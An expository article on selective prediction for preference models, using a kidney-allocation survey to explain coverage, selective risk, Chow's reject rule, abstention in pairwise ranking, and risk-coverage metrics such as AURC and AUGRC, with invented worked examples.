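# Accuracy and coverage when a preference model may abstain

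## A preference model that may decline to decide

A preference model takes two options and predicts which one a person, or a group of people, would choose. Suppose two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. One patient is 30 years old, had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis and has no other major health problems. The other is 70, had one drink a month and is otherwise just as healthy. Researchers ask many people which patient should get the kidney, fit a model to the answers, and use it to predict what somebody new would choose. The prediction is easy when almost everyone agrees, but people split on this pair, so a model that must always make a prediction will often be wrong about what a person would choose.

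The designers of such a model can instead let it abstain, or return no answer, when its prediction is unreliable. The model then answers fewer cases, but its answers usually agree with people's choices more often. Machine learning researchers study this tradeoff under the names selective prediction, selective classification and prediction with a reject option. They developed it mostly on tasks like reading printed characters and labelling photographs, where each case has a right answer. Preferences may have no single right answer, since two people can compare the same two patients and choose differently, but the basic definitions still apply.

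### From choices to scores

The data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one, and that pick is the human label for the case. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) collected 8,092 such labels for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, and the two patients above come from their survey. They described each patient by three features with two values each: age 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That gives eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Each of 289 people recruited online judged all 28 pairs. The study was a proof of concept, and the researchers did not advocate using its numbers in a real kidney exchange.

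To get from labels to predictions they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option $i$ a single positive number $p_i$. The probability that people choose A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

If we write $s_i = \ln p_i$ and call $s_i$ the option's score, the same formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

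For the two patients in the opening example, Freedman and colleagues estimated $p = 0.103$ for the 30-year-old heavy drinker and $p = 0.070$ for the 70-year-old light drinker, on a scale where the most popular profile has $p = 1$. The scores are $-2.271$ and $-2.659$, a difference of $0.388$, and the logistic function of $0.388$ is about $0.596$. So the model predicts that roughly 60% of people would give the kidney to the younger patient. The same calculation predicts that 99.7% would choose the most popular profile (30, light drinker, no cancer) over the least popular (70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission).

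Giving each option a single score is a strong simplification. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 votes on each pair, in which $a$ beats $b$ 63 times, $a$ beats $c$ 72 times and $b$ beats $c$ 58 times. The best-fitting model predicts 64, 71 and 59. It has only two free numbers to fit three shares, because the overall scale of the scores is arbitrary. The errors are small here, but they would be large if majorities preferred $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

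The model also pools all participants' choices. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), stresses that these choices varied greatly, and that some participants preferred a young heavy drinker to a young light drinker of equal health. The pooled scores predict that preference in about 9% of choices. A prediction can therefore miss the human label simply because the person who supplied it held a minority preference.

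### Adding the option to abstain

A selective model consists of a predictor $f$ and a selection function $g$. For a case $x$, the model answers $f(x)$ if $g(x) = 1$ and abstains if $g(x) = 0$. In a preference model, the case is a pair of options, so $g$ has to be applied to pairs of patients rather than single patients. The same patient can appear in one easy comparison and one hard one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses this pairwise setup for models that rank.

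In practice $g$ nearly always compares a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\tau$:

$$g_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a Bradley-Terry model, the obvious confidence score is the predicted winner's probability, which runs from 0.5 to 1. *CAMEL* (2026), a paper on models that predict which of two responses people prefer, uses the absolute value of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. For a Bradley-Terry model, this is the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. Both measures rank cases in the same order, so a threshold on either can select the same cases. On the paper's training data, errors clustered where the gap was small, and accuracy rose steeply as the gap widened. This suggests that abstaining when the gap is small could improve accuracy, though results on new data would be better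 evidence.

Now take $n$ cases with human labels $y_i$, and let $\ell_i = 1$ if the prediction differs from the label and $0$ if it matches. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)},$$

and selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. Coverage is the share of all cases that get an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases only. These are estimates from a sample; the theoretical versions replace the averages with expectations over all the cases the model might meet.

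*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) expresses the same quantities in counts. With $C$ correct answers and $E$ errors on $N$ questions, coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and selective risk is $E/(C+E)$. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero. A model that answers one question in a thousand and happens to get it right has a selective accuracy of 100%, so selective accuracy means little without coverage.

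The kidney scores show how abstaining might affect coverage and accuracy on real judgments. Freedman and colleagues built no abstaining model, but one can apply a threshold of 0.70 to their fitted probabilities. Five of the 28 pairs fall below it, all between profiles adjacent in the ranking, including the pair of patients in the opening example. If the fitted probabilities are right, a model that answers every pair would match a randomly chosen participant 84.6% of the time. Leaving those five pairs undecided cuts coverage to 82% and raises expected agreement to 88.9%. The model would have matched people on those five pairs about 65% of the time, so abstaining on them gives up more correct answers than errors.

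A threshold of this kind catches close calls, but not every kind of error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a review of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises where the model's features don't determine the outcome, or where the model has the wrong form to capture it. Novelty covers cases unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a patient has a serious disease that no survey question mentioned. A model that uses only age, drinking and cancer could return 0.95 for that patient, and the answer would pass the threshold.

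Abstention here always means that the model declines to decide. People can also decline, for instance by asking for a coin flip, but that is called indecision, and it may occur on different cases. When the model abstains, its prediction can still be kept. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) apply selective prediction to identifying molecules and keep rejected predictions as lower-confidence candidates for an expert to review.

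### Ten cases

The table lists the model's predictions on ten invented test cases, from most to least confident. Each row also gives the coverage and selective accuracy if the threshold is set at that row's confidence, so that the model answers that case and every case above it.

| Case | Confidence | Matches the human label | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | 10% | 100% |
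| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.91 | yes | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.88 | no | 40% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.82 | yes | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.77 | yes | 60% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 0.70 | yes | 70% | 85.7% |
| 8 | 0.64 | no | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.57 | no | 90% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 0.52 | yes | 100% | 70% |

Without abstaining, the model gets seven of ten cases right. With a threshold of 0.70, it answers seven cases and gets six right, for a selective accuracy of 85.7%. Abstaining looks worthwhile here because it removes two errors and only one correct answer.

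However, accuracy does not always rise as coverage falls. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.88 lowers selective accuracy to 75%, because it excludes three correct answers (cases 5, 6 and 7) but keeps the confident mistake in case 4. Accuracy reaches 100% only when the threshold is high enough to exclude case 4 as well, at 30% coverage. Abstaining only on case 10, a barely confident prediction that was correct, also lowers accuracy, from 70% at full coverage to 66.7%.

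The arithmetic behind this is simple. Dropping an error raises selective accuracy, and dropping a correct answer lowers it unless every answer was correct already. For a large population the same point holds with rates in place of single cases. Write $R(\phi)$ for the selective risk at coverage $\phi$, and $r(\phi)$ for the error rate among the cases that sit right at the threshold. Since $R(\phi)$ is the average of $r$ over the answered cases,

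$$\frac{dR}{d\phi} = \frac{r(\phi) - R(\phi)}{\phi}.$$

Cutting coverage reduces risk only where the cases at the threshold have a higher error rate than the average answered case. If error rates climb steadily as confidence falls, this holds at every threshold and the population curve is smooth. If some band of high-confidence cases has a high error rate, the curve has a bump that more data will not remove. The ups and downs in the table could easily be chance, because at 40% coverage a single case changes accuracy by 25 percentage points.

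Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define an ideal confidence score as one that ranks cases strictly by how badly the model does on them. Here, that means ranking every error below every correct answer. On the same ten predictions, such a score would raise accuracy at 70% coverage from 85.7% to 100%. They add that nobody can expect to have one.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Researchers often condense it into a single number, but someone who wants to use the model has to pick one point on it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to pose that choice. In the bounded-improvement version, the user sets a limit on selective risk and looks for the highest coverage within that limit. In the bounded-abstention version, the user sets a minimum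 coverage and looks for the lowest selective risk. If the user of the ten-case model wants at least 80% accuracy, the highest available coverage is 70%, at a threshold of 0.70. But a user who starts from the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step and stops at the first failure will stop at 30% coverage, because accuracy falls below 80% when case 4 is included and recovers only as cases 5 to 7 are added. If the user instead wants at least 80% coverage, the best available accuracy is 75%.

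### Where the idea comes from

Work on the reject option dates back at least to Chow (1957), who treated the reading of badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*. Chow considered minimising the expected loss from the system's decisions, and minimising its error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that this early work concentrated on the situation where the underlying probabilities are fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked what a learner can achieve from a finite sample. In their noise-free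 setting, some rule among the candidates labels every case correctly. If the list of candidate rules is finite, a learner can abstain whenever the rules that still fit the data disagree, never make an error, and with high probability still answer a guaranteed share of cases. With infinitely many candidates, that guaranteed share can fall to zero. Human choices are also noisy, so the result does not apply directly to preference models. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended the approach to deep neural networks. They took a trained network, used its largest output probability as the confidence score, and chose the threshold from a labelled sample. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the test images, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top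 five.

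## When abstaining is the right choice

Geifman and El-Yaniv's network kept its error rate to at most 2% on the images it labelled by leaving about 40% of the test images unlabelled. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad an unlabelled image is compared with a mislabelled one. A designer can account for this when choosing the threshold in two standard ways. The first is to set a penalty for each abstention and minimise the total penalty from abstentions and errors, and the second is to fix the share of cases the model must answer and minimise the error rate among them.

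### A price on each abstention

Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $d$. Let the conditional risk $r(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer on case $x$ would differ from the human label. Answering then has an expected loss of $r(x)$, so the model should answer when $r(x) < d$ and abstain when $r(x) > d$. Either choice is equally good when $r(x) = d$. Because the total loss is a sum over cases, choosing the action with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the expected total.

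This is Chow's rule, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces to Chow's 1957 paper.

Setting the costs of a correct answer and an error to 0 and 1 only fixes the scale. If the raw costs of a correct answer, an error and an abstention are $C_{\text{ok}}$, $C_{\text{err}}$ and $C_{\text{abs}}$, then

$$d = \frac{C_{\text{abs}} - C_{\text{ok}}}{C_{\text{err}} - C_{\text{ok}}}.$$

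If $d = 0.2$, five abstentions are as bad as one error, and the model should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Of the ten invented cases above, it answers the first five and gets one wrong, for a total loss of $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$. Answering all ten would have given a loss of 3. A threshold of 0.70 would have given a loss of only 1.6, because the model's answers to cases 6 and 7 happened to be correct. But if the confidence scores are accurate, the risks of error in those two cases are 0.23 and 0.30. Both are above 0.2, so answering gives a higher loss on average than abstaining. The expected losses are 1.46 with Chow's threshold, 1.59 with a threshold of 0.70 and 2.26 with no abstention.

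With two options, abstaining is useful only if its penalty $d$ is below 0.5. The more likely option always has a probability of at least one half, so the risk of answering, $r(x)$, never exceeds 0.5. If $d$ is above 0.5, answering always has the lower expected penalty, and if $d$ is exactly 0.5, abstaining does no better than answering even on a toss-up. For the two kidney patients in the opening example, the fitted probability was 0.596, so the risk is 0.404. A model with $d = 0.2$ abstains on them, and a model with $d = 0.45$ answers.

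The rule changes when some errors are worse than others. Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer A, and suppose that wrongly choosing A has a loss of 1 while wrongly choosing B has a loss of 3. The expected loss is then $1 - p$ for choosing A and $3p$ for choosing B. If abstaining has a loss of $d = 0.3$, the model should choose A when $p$ is above 0.7, choose B when $p$ is below 0.1, and abstain in between. The rule now has two thresholds that aren't symmetric around one half.

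### A minimum coverage

The second formulation is the bounded-abstention version of the choice, with a minimum coverage $c$ in place of a price:

$$\min_g \frac{E[r(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]} \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[g(x)] \ge c.$$

The best rule is to answer the share $c$ of cases with the lowest conditional risk. Suppose a model answers a group of cases with a risk of 0.35 and abstains on another group with a risk of 0.15, and each group makes up 2% of all cases. If the model instead abstains on the first group and answers the second, coverage stays the same, but the share of all cases that end in an error falls by $0.02 \times (0.35 - 0.15) = 0.004$. At 70% coverage, this lowers selective risk by about 0.6 percentage points. Such a swap is possible whenever the model answers a riskier case and skips a safer one, so the best rule never does that. Answering more than the required share doesn't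 help, since the extra cases are at least as risky as those already answered.

One detail remains when many cases have exactly the same risk. Let $\beta$ be the risk at which the model reaches the required coverage. The model answers everything below $\beta$ and nothing above it, and the cases at $\beta$ have to supply whatever coverage is still missing. Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, state this condition for pairs of options. If the model answers each pair at the boundary with probability $q$, the condition becomes

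$$q \cdot P(r = \beta) = c - P(r < \beta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{c - P(r < \beta)}{P(r = \beta)}.$$

The kidney survey has only 28 pairs, so the boundary between answering and abstaining matters. Suppose that all 28 come up equally often, no two have the same fitted probability, and the model must answer 80% of cases, or 22.4 pairs. The model answers the 22 safest pairs every time, answers the 23rd with probability 0.4, and abstains on the other five.

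*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy. The model picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and compares that answer's conditional risk with a threshold. The two formulations select the same cases when $d = \beta$, except possibly at the boundary, where answering and abstaining have equal expected loss under Chow's rule but the coverage requirement may mean answering a particular fraction of the cases.

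Setting a fixed penalty $d$ for abstaining and setting a required coverage give different results when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 80% of the pairs at one hospital have a risk below 0.2, but only 50% do at another. With $d = 0.2$, the model answers half the pairs at the second hospital. With a required coverage of 80%, recomputed for the new pairs, it still answers 80% of them and makes more errors. A fixed penalty makes sense if the harm from an abstention is stable, and a required coverage makes sense if the number of cases that people can review is fixed.

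Franc and colleagues prove the same result for the bounded-improvement version, which limits selective risk instead of coverage. That limit applies to the average risk of the answered cases, so the model can still answer for an individual patient whose risk is much higher. If the confidence scores of the ten cases are accurate, answering the first seven gives an expected selective risk of 14%, which meets a limit of 15%, but the seventh case has a risk of 30%.

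A coverage requirement limits how often the model may abstain. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on abstention when some errors are worse than others, points out that with such a limit there is no need to specify how bad an abstention is, but the relative severity of different errors must still be specified.

### Abstaining on pairs with ties

Ferrara and colleagues apply the coverage formulation to ranking. Their method, BALToR, takes an existing trained ranker and decides which pairs it should abstain on. Each pair has one of three labels: 1 if the first item is preferred, −1 if the second is, and 0 for a tie. Predicting a tie is an answer, so it counts towards coverage.

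The order in which a pair is presented shouldn't affect whether the model abstains. Ferrara and colleagues secure this by assuming a symmetric loss, meaning that an error costs the same after the two items and the label are reversed. If people's judgments also don't depend on the order, then

$$r(A,B) = \sum_y \ell(f(A,B), y)\,P(y \mid A,B) = \sum_y \ell(f(B,A), -y)\,P(-y \mid B,A) = r(B,A).$$

Both orders have the same risk, so they fall on the same side of the threshold. At the boundary, the model would also have to use a single random draw for both orders. The assumption about people could fail in a survey where participants tend to pick whichever patient they see first.

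BALToR needs a trained ranker, a target coverage $c$ and a calibration set, which here doesn't need labels. It has four steps:

1. For every pair in the calibration set, turn the two items' scores into probabilities for the three labels.
2. Turn those probabilities into an estimated risk. The simplest estimate is one minus the largest probability.
3. Find the value $\hat\beta$ that a share $c$ of the estimated risks fall below.
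4. Answer a new pair if its estimated risk is below $\hat\beta$, and abstain otherwise.

The last step leaves out the random draw at the boundary. This is harmless if estimated risks are rarely equal, but on the 28 kidney pairs it would give a coverage of 22/28, or 78.6%, instead of 80%.

Allowing ties changes which pairs look hard. One of the two probability models in the study is a version of Bradley-Terry with an extra parameter $\theta$:

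$$P(1) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + \theta e^{s_B}}, \qquad P(-1) = \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B} + \theta e^{s_A}},$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. If $\theta = 6$, two items with equal scores have a 71% chance of being tied, so the model can predict a tie with a risk of only 0.29. The risk is highest when the gap between the scores is about 1.7. There a tie and a preference for the higher-scoring item are equally likely, at 49% each, and the risk is 0.51. So this model abstains first on middling gaps, whereas a two-option model abstains first on gaps near zero. The risk can also exceed one half, which means that a price of 0.5 no longer rules out abstention.

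Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on four collections of search results, in which assessors had graded how relevant each document was to a query. OHSUMED contains 106 queries to a medical database, MQ2007 has about 1,700 queries, and Web-30k and Yahoo are much larger. They varied target coverage from 99% down to 70% and compared random abstention with three ways of estimating risk. "Confidence" uses the largest probability, "margin" uses the difference between the two largest, and "entropy" measures how spread out all three probabilities are.

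Random abstention left accuracy unchanged, as expected. Abstaining based on confidence or margin raised accuracy as coverage fell. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, margin did best on all four datasets, though its lead was statistically significant only on Web-30k, at coverages of 80% and below. Entropy did worse than random abstention on all four. With the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, confidence and margin performed about equally, and entropy helped on every dataset except Web-30k.

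Entropy can rank predictions incorrectly because it also depends on how the probability is divided among the labels the model didn't choose. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give a risk of 0.50, while 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 give a risk of 0.45. The second prediction is more likely to be right, but its entropy is higher, so an entropy threshold rejects it first.

An earlier version of the study, in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives accuracy with the confidence estimate for three of the datasets. The last column below can be calculated from the two before it.

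| Dataset | Probability model | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at 70% coverage | Implied accuracy on the 30% left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007 | Bradley-Terry | 67.9% | 70.6% | 62% |
| MQ2007 | Thurstone-Mosteller | 68.3% | 71.3% | 61% |
| Web-30k | Bradley-Terry | 47.1% | 47.6% | 46% |
| Web-30k | Thurstone-Mosteller | 47.0% | 47.7% | 45% |
| OHSUMED | Bradley-Terry | 56.2% | 57.8% | 52% |
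| OHSUMED | Thurstone-Mosteller | 57.3% | 59.4% | 52% |

These are small gains for giving up 30% of the answers. On Web-30k, the ranker was almost as accurate on the pairs it skipped as on the pairs it answered. On OHSUMED, accuracy varied by six to eight percentage points between splits of the data, which is several times the gain. Ties made up about 72% of the answered pairs in MQ2007, 59% in OHSUMED and 46% in Web-30k, so calling every answered pair a tie would have been right about as often as the ranker. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that a weak ranker limits what abstention can achieve.

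The evidence on coverage is much better. Actual coverage was within about 0.1 percentage points of the target on MQ2007, Web-30k and Yahoo, and the largest difference on OHSUMED was about 0.2 points. The proportions of the three labels among the answered pairs also stayed nearly constant, so the method did not reach its target by, for example, abstaining on every tie.

### What an undecided pair does to a ranking

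A ranker normally produces a total order, in which every item is above or below every other. A ranker that may leave some pairs undecided produces a partial order. In *Label Ranking with Abstention*, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011) describe a learner that declares two alternatives incomparable when it is not certain enough about their order.

Applying a threshold to pairwise probabilities can give inconsistent results. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.75 that A beats B, 0.75 that B beats C and 0.65 that A beats C. With a threshold of 0.70, it ranks A above B and B above C but abstains on A and C, although their order follows from the other two answers. Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, avoid this by deriving all the pairwise probabilities from a single probability distribution over complete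 rankings. They show that two standard families of such distributions, the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models, always produce proper partial orders.

In a two-option Bradley-Terry model, a threshold on probability is the same as a minimum gap $t$ between scores. If A is at least $t$ above B, and B is at least $t$ above C, then A is at least $2t$ above C, so the model also ranks A above C.

A model can rank one profile above another yet be undecided between each of them and a third. This must happen for some three consecutive profiles in the kidney survey's ranking, because the five pairs below the 0.70 threshold are all among its seven neighbouring pairs. If those three patients need the same kidney, the model rules out the lowest-ranked patient but doesn't choose between the other two. Selective accuracy is measured over pairs, so it doesn't show whether the answered pairs are enough to identify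 a single recipient.

### Abstaining because two options are similar

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, also put a price on abstaining from a pair, but their model doesn't follow Chow's rule. It abstains when the two inputs are close together, whatever the estimated risk. With $h$ as the scoring function, $\gamma$ as the distance threshold and $d$ as the price, the loss on a pair is

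$$\mathbb{1}[\text{wrong order under } h]\;\mathbb{1}[\|x - x'\| > \gamma] \;+\; d\;\mathbb{1}[\|x - x'\| \le \gamma].$$

Directly minimising the number of wrongly ordered pairs is usually intractable, so rankers are trained to minimise a smoother substitute loss. This works only if a low substitute loss means few wrongly ordered pairs. Mao and colleagues prove that no useful guarantee of this kind exists for common types of ranker, including linear functions and neural networks with bounded weights. These functions can't change quickly, so two nearby inputs get nearly equal scores, and the substitute loss is nearly the same whether their order is right or wrong. A guarantee is possible if the ranker abstains on pairs closer than $\gamma$. For a linear ranker trained with the hinge loss, and leaving aside a correction term, the excess error is at most the excess substitute loss divided by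 $\min(W\gamma, 1)$, where $W$ limits the size of the weights, so the guarantee weakens as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

One experiment used pairs of small photographs from CIFAR-10, ranked by category number. Without abstention, the loss was 8.33%. With an abstention penalty of 0.1, abstaining on pairs within a distance of 0.7 lowered the loss to 8.25%, while abstaining on pairs within 0.9 raised it to 8.54%. The improvement is smaller than the variation between training runs.

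There was so little to gain because distance was a poor guide to error here, as the losses at the other prices show. At a distance of 0.7, the loss rises from 8.25% to 11.20% as the price goes from 0.1 to 0.5, which implies that the model abstained on about 7.4% of pairs and would have got about 11% of those wrong. At a distance of 0.9, it abstained on about 59% of pairs and would have got fewer than 10% of them wrong. At a price of 0.1, by Chow's comparison, abstaining was therefore right at a distance of 0.7 but not at 0.9. The pairs it abstained on at either distance were not much harder than the average pair.

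A distance rule, which abstains when two options are close together, could be a worse guide for moral preferences. The two patients in the opening example differ in age and drinking, and people split about 60 to 40 on them. Two young patients who differ only in drinking are closer together, but the fitted model predicts that 91% of choices would favour the light drinker. The rule could therefore abstain on the easier pair and answer the harder one.

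### Whether anyone can state the price of a moral error

Chow's rule is optimal if someone can supply $d$. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when errors and abstentions have costs in different units, and Ferrara and colleagues call it "very challenging" to establish one cost relative to the other. In kidney allocation, for example, an error might deny the organ to a patient whom most people would have chosen, while an abstention might take an hour of a committee's time.

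In the moral case, an error is a mismatch with a human label. A mismatch seems less bad on a pair that splits people 60 to 40 than on a pair where 99% agree, but a single value of $d$ treats the two as equally bad. How bad it is to abstain also depends on what happens to the case afterwards. Some people would reject any trade-off between errors and abstentions. Someone who thinks a model should never choose between patients is in effect setting $d = 0$, and no number of correct answers would change that person's mind.

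A coverage requirement still sets a penalty for abstaining, but does so implicitly. If the model must answer 70% of the ten invented cases, it answers a case with a risk of 0.30 and abstains on one with a risk of 0.36, as if the penalty for abstaining were between those two values. Whoever chose the 70% has accepted, possibly without noticing, that roughly three abstentions are as bad as one error.

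An exact value of $d$ may not be necessary, though. Suppose the people responsible can agree only that $d$ lies between 0.1 and 0.25. For any value in that range, the model should answer the first three of the ten cases and abstain on the last four. Only cases 4, 5 and 6, with risks of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.23, depend on the exact value. For the opening pair of kidney patients, abstaining is right whenever $d$ is below 0.404. It seems more realistic to ask people for a range, and show them the cases it does not settle, than to ask for a single number.

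## How to report accuracy and coverage together

Readers who disagree about how much an abstention should count against a model can still use the same test results if the report gives accuracy and coverage together. In the ten invented cases, the same predictions had an accuracy of 100%, 85.7% or 70%, depending on how many cases the model answered.

Reporting coverage with each accuracy figure helps, but one pair of figures per model isn't enough to rank two models. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 cases and gets 60 right (85.7% accuracy), while model B answers 50 and gets 45 right (90%). If B had to answer 20 more cases, it could get none or all of them right, so its accuracy at 70% coverage could be anywhere from 64.3% to 92.9%. A's accuracy at 50% coverage could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Either model could therefore be more accurate at either coverage.

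Someone who knows the loss $d$ from each abstention can at least choose between the two settings as they stand. Per 100 cases, A's loss is $10 + 30d$ and B's is $5 + 50d$, so B is better when $d$ is below 0.25 and A is better when it is above. But A with a stricter threshold might have a lower loss than either.

### The curve and its baselines

The risk-coverage curve for the ten cases has ten points. The table lists each point with its generalised risk, which is the number of errors among the answered cases divided by ten, so the undecided cases count in the denominator.

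| Coverage | Errors among answered cases | Selective risk | Generalised risk | Selective risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.222 |
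| 100% | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Average | | 0.164 | 0.12 | 0.065 |

A plot of the curve should include two baselines. Random abstention gives a flat line at the full-coverage risk, here 0.30, because a random subset has the same expected error rate as the whole set. Perfect ordering, which ranks every error below every correct answer, gives the values in the last column. The ten-case curve lies between the two baselines except at 90% coverage, where it rises above the random line.

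Perfect ordering also shows whether a target is reachable. If the model gets a share $p$ of all cases right and answers a share $c$, its selective accuracy cannot exceed $\min(1, p/c)$. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, recommend checking this limit before working on the confidence score. They gave patients' clinical findings to eight small language models, none of which ranked the right diagnosis first in more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases. If such a model answers 10% of the cases, its accuracy can't exceed 46%, however good its confidence scores are. The ranker that Ferrara and colleagues tested on Web-30k was 47.1% accurate at full coverage, so it could have reached 67% at 70% coverage, but it reached only 47.6%.

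### Summarising the curve in one number

Let $E_k$ be the number of errors among the $k$ most confident of $n$ cases. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) and the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) are then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{n}.$$

AURC is the average selective risk over the $n$ possible coverages, following the convention in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). For the ten cases it is 0.164. Lower is better, and a model can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that AURC mixes these two effects, so a lower value doesn't show that the confidence scores are better.

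Excess AURC is meant to separate the model's error rate from how well its confidence scores rank its answers. It is the model's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering. With three errors in ten cases, a perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.065, the lowest any confidence score could achieve. Subtracting this from the model's 0.164 leaves 0.100 (calculated from unrounded values), which comes from errors that rank above correct answers.

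AUGRC is the average share of all cases in which the model gives a wrong answer. For the ten cases it is 0.12. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed it and showed how it depends on two simpler quantities:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy at full coverage and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. The ten cases contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct answer and an error, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them, so $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.714. If two models have the same accuracy, AUGRC and $\text{AUROC}_f$ always rank them in the same order.

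The formula gives 0.105 for the ten cases and the table gives 0.12 because they follow different conventions. The formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines, and the table averages the ten values. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, shows that the gap equals the full-coverage error rate divided by $2n$, which could reverse a close comparison between models of different accuracy. With 1,000 cases and the same error rate, the gap would be only 0.00015.

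AURC has the same problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points from coverage $1/n$ to 1 and divides the area under the line by the width of that range. On the ten cases this gives 0.166, or 0.149 without the division. Some papers also multiply the result by 100 or 1,000, so a report should give the formula along with the number.

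### The case against AURC

An error at a high confidence remains among the answered cases at nearly every coverage, so it counts many times. An error with rank $k$, where rank 1 is the most confident, adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{1}{j} \quad \text{to AURC and} \quad \frac{n-k+1}{n^2} \quad \text{to AUGRC.}$$

In the ten cases, the error in case 4 contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.164, and the errors in cases 8 and 9 contribute 0.034 and 0.021. The same three errors contribute 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02 to AUGRC. The imbalance in AURC grows with the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a large population an error's weight is $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with equal or lower confidence. This weight averages 1 but has no upper limit. With 10,000 cases,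 an error in the most confident answer has 9.8 times the average weight in AURC, but about twice the average weight in AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues object that this makes AURC inconsistent. They argue that a summary should improve when either accuracy or the ordering improves and the other stays the same, but AURC doesn't always do so. Two more invented models with ten predictions each show how this can happen.

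| Model | Confidence ranks of its errors | Accuracy at full coverage | $\text{AUROC}_f$ | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.13 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.22 |

Model X is more accurate and orders its answers better, but its AURC is worse because its most confident answer is wrong. Its AURC is even worse than the 0.30 that random ordering would give. X has a much better AUGRC than the other model.

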